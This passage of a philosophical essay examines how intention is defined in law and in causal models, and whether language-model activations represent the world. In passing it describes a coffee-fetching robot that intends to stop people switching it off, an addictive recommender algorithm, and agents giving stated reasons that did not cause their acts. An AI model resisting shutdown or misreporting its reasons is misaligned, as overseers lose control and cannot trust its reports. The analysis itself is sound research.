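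Oblique intent covers some side effects. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the plane. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. The American Model Penal Code, which many states have adapted, calls this acting "knowingly" and ranks it just below acting "purposely". English judges tell juries that they may not infer intention unless death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. Because this direction only limits when juries may infer intention, it leaves open whether such foresight is a kind of intention or only evidence of it.

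Suppose the bomb has only a 10% chance of going off. The deaths are then unlikely, but they are almost certain *if the bomber gets what he wants*, so Ashton's definition of oblique intent covers them. He also reports a proposed exception, under which we shouldn't accuse someone who acts to avoid a harm of obliquely intending that harm. For example, a father in a burning building throws his child from a window, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury, because the child would otherwise die.

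By the same standard, a person who has a tooth pulled obliquely intends the pain. That sounds odd as a description of her mind but makes more sense as a rule about responsibility, since people can't excuse what they knowingly do to others by saying they had a different aim. The action criterion is about what explains an event, so direct intent matches it more closely.

Ashton wants definitions that apply to algorithms as well as people. He lists ten things an agent needs before it can intend anything, including a choice of actions, a causal model for predicting their results, and preferences about the future. The agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. It also meets the last condition if it merely had another option that it foresaw as less likely to cause the result.

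The second way is too easy to satisfy. Bob could have left the matches in the drawer, which would have made the loss of the car less likely, so he would count as directly intending the loss. Even a careful driver would count as directly intending her accidents, because she could have stayed at home. Ashton recognizes this problem, noting that an autonomous car built to avoid every such outcome might never leave the garage. Dropping the second way would solve the problem, but we would then need to know what aiming at something is.

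### The chairman and the environment

People sometimes judge that an agent brought about a side effect intentionally. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe reported an experiment with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half of them read about a vice-president who tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can, so they start the programme, and it harms the environment. In this group, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he helped the environment intentionally.

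Neither legal notion explains this difference. The chairman aims only at profit, so he directly intends neither the harm nor the help. He is equally sure of both, so if oblique intent applies to one, it should apply to the other.

Knobe's explanation is that moral judgments play a part in the concept of intentional action itself, so people need to know whether a side effect is bad before they can say whether someone brought it about intentionally. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested instead that people want to blame the chairman, and say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like excusing him. On this view, people's answers reflect how they use the word in conversation rather than the concept itself.

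Edouard Machery argued that morality isn't needed to explain the effect. Suppose a thirsty man orders the largest smoothie in the shop. If the cashier tells him that it now costs a dollar more and he says he doesn't care, most people think he paid the extra dollar intentionally. If the cashier instead tells him that it comes in a free commemorative cup, people are much less inclined to say that he got the cup intentionally. Machery explains this by saying that we think people accept costs intentionally for the sake of a benefit. The case is a problem for Adams and Steadman's account, since nobody blames a man for paying a dollar. But the chairman doesn't seem to regard the harm as a cost, because he says he doesn't care about it. Richard Holton proposed that knowingly breaking a norm is enough for breaking it intentionally, while someone who conforms to a norm intentionally has to be guided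 by it. His proposal fits the chairman's case better than the smoothie case, which involves no norm, so there may be more than one effect.

In later surveys, people were much less willing to say that the chairman *intended* to harm the environment, or that he started the programme in order to harm it. This fits Bratman's view that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending to do it. If most people are right that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, his case, like that of Huoranszki's spider, is a reason not to treat the action criterion as a necessary condition, because no intention to harm the environment explains what he did.

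### Guaranteeing the outcome

Several researchers have tried to define aiming at a result by asking what would have removed the agent's reason for acting. Their definitions use causal models, which consist of a set of variables and an equation for each that determines its value from the variables it depends on. In Bob's case, the garage burns if and only if he lights the fire, and if it burns, the insurer pays and the car is destroyed. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. For example, we can set the payout to "yes" and work out what follows if Bob doesn't light the fire.

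Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add probabilities for what the agent believes and a number for how much she values each outcome. They start from the idea that an agent intends a result if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In the simplest form of their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good for her.

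Bob is their example, but the payoffs here are invented. Suppose that he values the payout at 50, the loss of the garage at −20, and the loss of Alice's car, which he would feel bad about, at −5. Lighting the fire is then worth 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 to him, and not lighting it is worth 0. To test whether he intended an outcome, we suppose that it is guaranteed to happen even if he doesn't light the fire, and check whether not lighting it would then be worth at least 25 to him.

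| Guaranteed, whatever Bob does | Value to Bob of not lighting the fire | At least 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The payout | 50 | Yes |
| The loss of the car | −5 | No |
| The burning of the garage | 25 | Yes |
| The payout and the loss of the car | 45 | Yes |

Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to burn the garage if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to burn the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He did intend the garage to burn, even though losing it is bad for him. If it were going to burn down anyway, he would get the payout and lose the car without lighting the fire, so lighting it would gain him nothing.

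The definition generally counts means as intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off. The robot intends each of these steps because it could skip any step that was certain to happen anyway.

### Why the set of outcomes has to be minimal

Sometimes no single outcome passes the test. Suppose a woman gives to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and pay less tax. Each of these is worth 4 to her, and the donation costs her 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If we guarantee one benefit whether or not she gives, keeping her money is worth 4, so she still gives. If we guarantee two, keeping it is worth 8, so she doesn't. The definition therefore has to test sets of outcomes and count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set that passes.

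But then almost anything could count as intended. The last row of the table shows that the payout and the loss of the car together pass the test, although the loss contributes nothing. The definition therefore requires the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it passes. The payout passes by itself, so the loss of the car is excluded. The newsletter that the charity sends its donors is excluded for the same reason, while each of the woman's three benefits belongs to a minimal pair.

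An effect can also be welcome without being intended. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and her losing the car is worth 10 to him. Lighting the fire is then worth 40 to him overall, so a guaranteed payout of 50 is still enough to stop him. He enjoys the loss of the car but doesn't intend it. If the loss is instead worth 30 to him, lighting the fire is worth 60. Neither a guaranteed payout (50) nor a guaranteed loss of the car (30) would then stop him, but both together (80) would, so he intends both. That seems reasonable, since he would now have burnt the garage for either one alone.

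If mercy and greed would each have been enough to make Davidson's poisoner act, the definition implies that he intended both to spare Charles pain and to be rid of him. But he may have acted on only one of these motives. The calculation uses only the agent's beliefs and values, so it can't determine which motive he acted on.

Minimality can also exclude an outcome that the agent seems to intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each and studying subtracts 1, so studying is worth 19. If she is guaranteed the grades, she also gets the job, and not studying is worth 20. If she is guaranteed only the job, not studying is worth 10. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to make not studying better, so the minimal set leaves out the job, and the student apparently doesn't intend to get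 one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her. The grades are then a means and the accomplishment is a separate end, so the minimal set is the accomplishment and the job. This fix is worrying because we have to know which results are ends before we can build a model that identifies them correctly.

### Possible outcomes and actual ones

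An agent who acts on a variable may not intend the value it ends up with. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, she didn't intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the agent intends the best value she thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender algorithm that shows a user addictive videos to keep him watching. Now and then he falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its best possible score. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends him to "watch" only when he is asleep, even though it can't affect whether he falls asleep.

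Their full definition therefore guarantees outcomes only in particular circumstances. Let π be the agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions, and let π̂ be an alternative policy. The agent's expected value must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\big]$$

where the right-hand side is what the agent would get from π̂ if the outcomes *Y* took the values they have under π in the circumstances *W*. Both the outcomes and the circumstances must be minimal. When the user is asleep, the app keeps running whatever the algorithm shows, so guaranteeing it makes no difference, and those circumstances drop out. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, its decision was a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The model has to be the agent's own because, for example, Chisholm's nephew didn't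 know that the pedestrian was his uncle.

### What we compare and how we divide things up

The result of the test can depend on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each has an overhead of 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 8. If the second were guaranteed to support 5 schools, it would be worth 9 and he would choose it instead. The schools therefore pass the test by themselves, and he apparently doesn't intend to support any clinics. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the set of alternatives, and suggest including a default, such as doing nothing, and any action that society expects.

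This choice matters for harmful side effects too. Suppose a farmer can gain 5 by spraying lightly, which kills bees worth 2 to her, or gain 10 by spraying heavily, which kills bees worth 10. She sprays lightly, for a value of 3. If heavy spraying killed only as many bees as light spraying, it would be worth 8, so comparing the two implies that she intended the smaller loss. She did spray lightly *in order to* keep the loss that small, but she didn't intend to kill any bees. Comparing light spraying with not spraying gives the better answer, that she didn't intend the loss, because not spraying while losing the same bees would be worth −2.

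Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting a man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intended to hit him but not to kill him, because only the collision stops the trolley. If one variable covers both, she intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single-variable model is right for someone who can't imagine hitting him without killing him. That test is reasonable, but it implies that anyone who can imagine this didn't intend to kill him. A court could avoid the problem by appealing to oblique intent, since the death is practically certain either way.

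All of this assumes that the agent chose the action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Davidson's climber had no alternative at the moment his hand went slack, so he didn't let go intentionally. This seems right, but we have to know already that his hand slipped to leave the alternatives out of the model. The definitions help sort an action's results into intended outcomes and side effects, but they don't solve the problem of deviant causal chains.

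### Inferring intentions from behaviour

We often don't know what an agent believes or values, especially if it is a machine, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. We fix one or more outcomes, tell the agent or let it find out, and see whether it changes its policy. If it does, and fixing only some of those outcomes would not have been enough to make it change, the agent intended them.

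They prove that the two definitions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning it chooses a policy with the highest expected value under every possible intervention. The second is that the agent prefers its original policy to an alternative only when the original is strictly better. Without the second assumption, Bob might light the fire even if he knew the garage was about to burn down anyway, because he would lose nothing by it, and we couldn't tell from his behaviour that he had intended the garage to burn.

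No real agent meets the first assumption, and the behavioural definition also applies to systems that hardly seem to be agents. If someone keeps a room warm with another heater, the thermostat stops switching on the boiler, so by this definition the thermostat intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and hold that attributing intent is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

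Their first test uses other researchers' results from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level. It had learned to reach the end and didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it. Strictly, the first result shows only that getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for running to the end, since nobody checked every combination of outcomes.

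The other tests are short demonstrations with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and that newer models far surpass. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it answered the question about aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get the user medical attention. When told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user said "apple". When its instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation first to monkeys and then to the fruit.

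One test result looks wrong. GPT-4 translated a text with dangerous contents for a user, but refused when the user added that they already had the dangerous knowledge. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so by the definition it had intended to give the user that knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user named it. Or it may have recognised the text all along, but the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They think the result might be correct if the second explanation is true.

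Either way, the extra sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. An intervention should change only one variable, but anything we add to a prompt also gives the model new information and may change what it is trying to do. The same doubt applies to the tests that came out as expected. Mentioning an ambulance guarantees medical attention, but it also makes the text resemble different conversations in the training data. Varying the wording over many trials could show which of these changes affects the model's response.

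### Commitment and degrees of intention

Another way to tell what an agent intends is to see what it does after failing. In Cohen and Levesque's account of intention as choice with commitment, an agent keeps pursuing a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will. If the insurer loses Bob's claim, he will send another. If Alice's car survives the fire, he won't go back to destroy it. So this approach also counts the payout as intended and the car's destruction as a side effect, without needing numbers for how much Bob values each. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the framework can't express such values or counterfactuals, which makes it hard to weigh one reason against another. But it can handle plans that unfold over time, whereas both definitions based on causal models treat the agent as making a single choice.

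Recent proposals make intention a matter of degree. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, use five measures from information theory. An action scores as more intentional if:

- the agent's surroundings leave open what it will do;
- it acts despite cues that made the action less likely;
- its past actions help to predict the next one;
- no single event around it predicts the action;
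- many events taken together predict it better than they do separately.

They predict that an agent that plans with a model of the world will score higher than one that acts at random or by reflex, but they have not yet tested this. Some ordinary intentional actions will probably score badly, such as a driver stopping at a red light, which she does on purpose even though the light alone predicts it. The measures also score actions, not their results, so they can't be used to distinguish Bob's payout from Alice's car, since both come from the same action and share one set of scores.

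In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The average places a system on one of five levels, and higher levels call for more human oversight. Their only example is a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts, which they score at about 3.0. They say the scale still needs validating. Averaging is a doubtful choice if the score is supposed to measure intention. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level, even though an agent that foresees nothing can't aim at any result.

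Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), introduces an "intention quotient" for judging, after a system has caused harm, whether it acted intentionally. It also introduces a separate measure of the system's agency. Separating them makes sense because an agent may do everything it can to bring about a result over which it has little power.

Criminal law also grades states of mind, but by the person's relation to a particular result. Recklessness ranks below purpose and knowledge, and means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. Negligence ranks below recklessness, and means that the person should have been aware of the risk but may not have been. With the same match, Bob can act purposely towards the payout, knowingly towards the car, and recklessly towards a neighbour who might have been asleep next door.

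## Whether the internal states of language models are about the world

When a language model prints "Reno is in Nevada", the sentence has derived aboutness, like a sentence in a book. Whether anything inside the model is about Reno is a separate question. Users never see the activations that lead to the sentence, so they can't give those activations a meaning by reading them.

### Form without meaning

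In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese words. Unlike Searle's Chinese room, which was about understanding, Harnad's problem is only about whether the symbols have meanings of their own. He thought that connecting some of the computer's symbols to what it senses could solve the problem.

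Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. Two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. Its answers may sound sensible, but it has never encountered coconuts, so it can't connect the signal "coconut" with them. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form (the marks or sounds themselves) can't learn meaning, which relates form to something outside language.

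They also predicted that the octopus would fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This counts against the prediction but not against the main argument, since Block's lookup table would answer plausibly too. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) bases the argument on what a model can learn from text. A model can learn that "Paris" often occurs with "France" and "capital", but that is a pattern in how people describe the world rather than in the world itself.

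### A chain through other people's words

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols. Their reply starts from what people know by hearsay. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have read or heard about it from others, who may have learned about it the same way. A language model is one more link in such a chain. The things people saw, measured and visited partly shaped the text it trains on.

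A language model is connected to the world only through text, while a person is also connected to it directly. Harnad accepts that people can learn new words from descriptions, but only if they have already learned some other words from experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that connecting a word to a sensory image only connects one representation to another, and we would still need to know what makes the image about anything. That seems right, but showing that the senses don't solve the problem by themselves doesn't show that text does.

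Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises a different difficulty, which is that people often talk about coconuts when there are none around or when the coconuts are imaginary, so the word is a poor sign that coconuts are present. This matters less for lasting facts such as Reno's location, since most of what people write about where Reno is is correct.

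A history of human use may be enough to make a model's *words* refer. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that models train on strings that people have long used to refer to things. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reaches a similar conclusion using Millikan's theory, on which people keep copying a word because of what it does for speakers and hearers. "Birmingham", for example, survives because it gets people to think of Birmingham. A model that has learned to use the word as people do produces another copy with the same function, so its outputs can be meaningful even if none of its internal states is about anything. Rhee thinks a history of use doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and that explaining this requires looking at the model's activations.

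### What training rewards

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning favoured the state because it carried that information. The second condition, which comes from teleosemantics, is harder for language models to meet because the first and longest stage of their training rewards predicting the next word correctly, whether or not the text is true. In this stage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable.

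Grindrod argues that training a model to predict the next word can't give it functions that involve the world. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions don't refer to anything would presumably predict the next word just as well, so successful prediction doesn't require a connection to anything outside the text.

Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2024 that a system rewarded only for prediction might still have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may help it predict. Natural selection favours only reproduction, but animals that kept track of their surroundings reproduced more. For example, suppose a model's training texts often mention which of two cities is further east. Memorising the answer for every pair among 1,000 cities would take 499,500 entries, but a model could work out all of them from 1,000 longitudes.

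This is a good answer to the claim that predicting words *rules out* keeping track of the world. It doesn't fully answer Grindrod, because storing the longitudes of cities would be just as useful to a model trained on a long series of novels about an invented continent. The need to predict text can explain why a model has something like a map, but whether the map is of a real place depends on where the text came from.

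Modern chatbots are also trained further. In one common method, people rank a model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to score well. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model a function that involves the world, since whether an answer is true depends on how things are. States that help to produce true answers are kept in training because of the information they carry. Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively minor stage of training would matter so much. But the later stage might change what existing states are for, as more recent selection did with penguins' flippers.

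### Reading an activation and changing it

Researchers look for such states with *probes*. A probe is a small model, separate from the language model, that learns to predict some property of an input from the activations the input produces. The simplest kind is linear. If *h* is the list of activations for a city's name, the probe estimates its longitude as

$$\hat\lambda = w\cdot h+b$$

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are the same for every city. Researchers fit them on some cities and test them on others.

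A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about longitude, but not that the model uses that information. Suppose the probe's estimate is ten times the second activation in the list. For Reno that activation is −12, so the estimate is −120, meaning 120° west. If the later layers use only the first activation, the probe will be just as accurate, but the second activation will have no effect on the model's answers.

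Probes can also detect a property other than the one they were trained to detect. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained to distinguish statements a model represents as true from those it represents as false. The probes often failed on negated sentences. A probe that classified "Paris is in France" correctly might misclassify "Paris is not in France", which suggests that it was detecting some other property that usually accompanies truth in the training examples, such as whether the words commonly occur together.

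An intervention is a stronger test. To raise the probe's estimate by Δ degrees, one can replace *h* with

$$h' = h+\frac{\Delta}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

and let the model continue from there. Paris is at about 2° east and Prague at about 14°. If we raise the estimate for Paris to 30°, the model should now answer that Paris is east of Prague, while its answers about the language people speak in Paris should stay the same. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. If the model passes, the state does more than carry information, because the model uses it to answer questions about location.

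Williams argues that map-like correspondences have to meet the same requirement. They are easy to find, so one counts as a representation only if the system's use of it explains how the system succeeds at a task. He adds that even a correspondence the model uses might be primarily with the text rather than the world. If words for nearby places tend to occur in similar sentences, a model that keeps track of the sentences will have a map of the places as a by-product.

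### Board games and maps

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid and turn over their opponent's. They didn't give it the board or the rules. A probe could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe read a square differently, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Measured against that board, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The method worked equally well for positions that can't occur in a real game, so the network could not have memorised the answers.

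Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe, but Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that a linear one works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by whether they are black or white. A network's states may therefore divide up a game differently from how researchers first describe it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that, for this reason, the contents of language models' states might be partly or wholly alien to us.

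They also think Othello is one case where prediction alone may be enough for aboutness, because the position on the board determines which moves are legal. But a computer generated most of the games, so there were usually no physical discs or boards for the states to be about. At most, the states represent positions in an abstract game.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 language models the names of about 40,000 places. They fitted a linear probe to predict a place's location from the largest model's internal states. The probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in location among places not used to fit it. Probes for the dates of historical events and deaths gave similar results. This is strong evidence that the models' internal states carry information about places and dates, but the probe results alone don't show what the models use that information for.

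Interventions on much larger models have since given better evidence that models use such representations. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activations that seemed to stand for Texas, although the question doesn't mention it. When they replaced these with the corresponding activations for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" wouldn't explain this change. However, their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

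In a paper from the same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. But when they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, the formula that best fitted its answers looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula varied from one set of solar systems to another. They also found that networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both.

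The two Othello results are compatible. A probe can find nearly the whole board in a network's activations, even if the network relies mainly on a cruder summary when it learns a new task. Learning to predict data therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has a state about whatever produced the data. How much of the world a network tracks may depend on how much its task requires.

### Attitudes as well as concepts

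Even if we knew which activations stood for Texas, we wouldn't know what the model believed about Texas, if anything. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding a system's concepts from finding its propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if the system represents that there is an earthquake, it matters whether the system believes this, is supposing it, or has it as a goal.

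Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* reproduces his example of a chess program. The log records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. No log could be complete, since a system may have infinitely many attitudes, but a log could record those active at the time.

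Researchers can edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the method is fragile, depends on the wording of the prompt and deals only with belief-like states. Direction of fit suggests how to look for goals. In a game, a state that works like a belief about the position of the opponent's king should change when the king moves. A state that works like a goal of trapping the king should stay the same until the king is trapped, while the program changes its moves.

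Chalmers is willing to use broader versions of "belief" and "goal" that don't require a mind. A thermostat could then represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70. This avoids a dispute about whether AI systems have minds, but an entry in the log then wouldn't show that the system has original aboutness.

### Where a model puts Reno

Suppose a probe finds a pattern of activation that tracks longitude in some language model, and the model passes the intervention test. The model correctly puts Los Angeles at 118° west, but it puts Reno at 117° west, when Reno is at almost 120° west. Many people would also guess that Reno is east of Los Angeles, because Nevada is east of California. Either the model has misrepresented Reno, or it has correctly represented what people tend to write about Reno.

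The information that the pattern carries doesn't settle whether it is about where cities are or where the texts suggest they are. Across all cities, the pattern correlates with their actual longitudes, and probably even better with the longitudes that the texts suggest. Fodor's theory favours the texts. If Reno had been somewhere else, the texts would have been different, and so would the activation. But if someone had changed the texts, the activation would have changed even if Reno had stayed where it is. The link from the texts to the activation doesn't depend on the link from the city to the activation, so on Fodor's theory the activation can't mean the city.

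According to function theories, whether a language model's internal states are about the world depends on its training. If the model was trained only to predict text, Neander would say that the training favoured responding to text, but not as a means of responding to cities. Placing Reno at 117° is then not a mistake, provided that it helps the model predict what people write. If later training rewarded true answers, responding to text was a means of getting Reno's location right, and the model has misrepresented that location.

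The 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disputes the second half of this. It argues that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs, because people's ratings express their beliefs. If the raters also think Reno is east of Los Angeles, they will reward the wrong answer. That is true, but a child whose teacher makes the same mistake has a false belief about Reno, not a true one about her teacher. Unlike a model that only ever gets ratings, though, the child can find out by going there. The objection seems strong when ratings are the only feedback, but weaker when the raters check an atlas.

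The aboutness of a model's states isn't necessarily derived just because people chose what to reward. A police dog learns to detect explosives because a handler rewards it, but its state is surely about the smell or the explosives, whatever the handler thinks. One difference is that the dog wants the reward.

Theories based on need are least favourable to the model here, because nothing happens to it if it is wrong about Reno. A copy can sit on a disk for years, like the robot with a flat battery. If we define viability as the chance that people will still be using the model next year, scrambling everything it stores about places would probably lower its viability. Its longitudes would then carry semantic information in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense, but so does the astronomer's belief about Andromeda if her salary depends on it. The state criterion also gives a divided answer. The longitude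 state can pass on the weaker reading of "matters to the entity", which requires only that the model's processing use the thing represented, but it probably fails on the stronger one.

Dennett would ask which interpretation best predicts what the model does. Crediting it with the belief that Reno is east of Los Angeles would predict its answers about routes and directions. The texts explain how it came to have this false belief, so on this view the model has made a mistake. This approach needs no probe, but it attributes content to the model as a whole, and the activation itself need not represent anything. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that fluent language makes people see a mind even when they know they are dealing with a computer. That is a reason to test an interpretation on new predictions, which Dennett's view already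 requires.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would deny that the model is mistaken. He says a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to the thermometer, and he thinks the same is true of language models. If original content has to come from conscious experience, no result about longitudes could show otherwise, since it would leave open whether the model has experiences. Kriegel's version of this view is more lenient because he lets unconscious states get their content from interpretation, which leads back to Dennett's answer.

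### Cameras, tools and training on success

Many current models process images as well as text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this doesn't solve the grounding problem. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. This model would have far richer data than a language model, but its task would still be to predict what comes next in a record of other creatures' lives. Keshet adds that models with image input often make little use of the image and answer from patterns in text. A robot body doesn't help by itself either. If engineers use an already trained language model to turn instructions into a robot's motor commands, the model's states have the same history as before.

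Training a model on whether its actions succeed makes more difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language, and the robot's posture and movements together. Some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot change things in the right way. Suppose a self-driving truck uses our model's longitudes and is rewarded in training for reaching its destination. If it puts Reno at 117° west, it will stop about 240 kilometres too far east, and this will count as a failure even if no rater believes anything about Reno.

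Such training also helps with an objection in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026). Any internal model of the world leaves things out, and the paper argues that nothing in the system determines which omissions are correct, so people have to decide. For the truck, an error of a few metres may make no difference, but an error of 240 kilometres does. People chose the destination, but given the destination, the roads determine how accurate the truck has to be.

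Tools allow a model to correct itself while it works. A software agent can look up Reno's coordinates, calculate the distance to Los Angeles and revise its answer. This makes it less clear which state is about Reno. The model's activations may still represent the city's longitude as 117° W while the agent's notes list it as 120° W, and the agent will act on the notes. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts of such a system may get their content in different ways. If so, a probe could read the model's activations accurately and still be wrong about which longitude the agent will use.

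## Whether a stated intention was the cause: evidence from people and language models

The software agent may say that it deleted a file to free up disk space, but that was its reason only if it deleted the file *because* of that aim, in Davidson's sense. An agent can therefore satisfy one clause of the action criterion without the other, by explaining an event with an intention that didn't cause it.

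One way to check whether a stated intention caused an act is to change the supposed intention and see whether the act changes, as the difference-making test requires. Another is to change the act and see whether the agent's explanation changes with it. Psychologists can seldom run the first check on people, but researchers can run both on language models.

### People who explain a choice they did not make

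In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. On three of the fifteen pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials. Even if later reports of suspicion are counted as detections, about three quarters of the switches went undetected. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

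Most people who missed the switch explained a choice they hadn't made. One participant said he liked earrings, but the woman he had pointed to wasn't wearing any, so earrings can't have been why he chose her. Others seemed to remember their real reason. For example, one said "because she smiled" while holding a photograph of a woman who wasn't smiling. The explanations on switched trials were about as detailed and confident as those on unswitched trials.

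This shows that people can make up a reason after the fact without realising it, but not that they usually do, since the reasons they gave on ordinary trials may have been the real ones. Participants still pointed on purpose, because each intended to point to one photograph and did. Their mistake was about which photograph they had chosen and what had made it attractive.

### Felt intentions without movements

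Wilder Penfield's patients noticed when they moved without intending to. Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) reported different results in seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the surgeon stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong urge to move a hand or foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, but sensors on their muscles recorded no activity. When the surgeon stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved but felt no intention to move and denied having done so.

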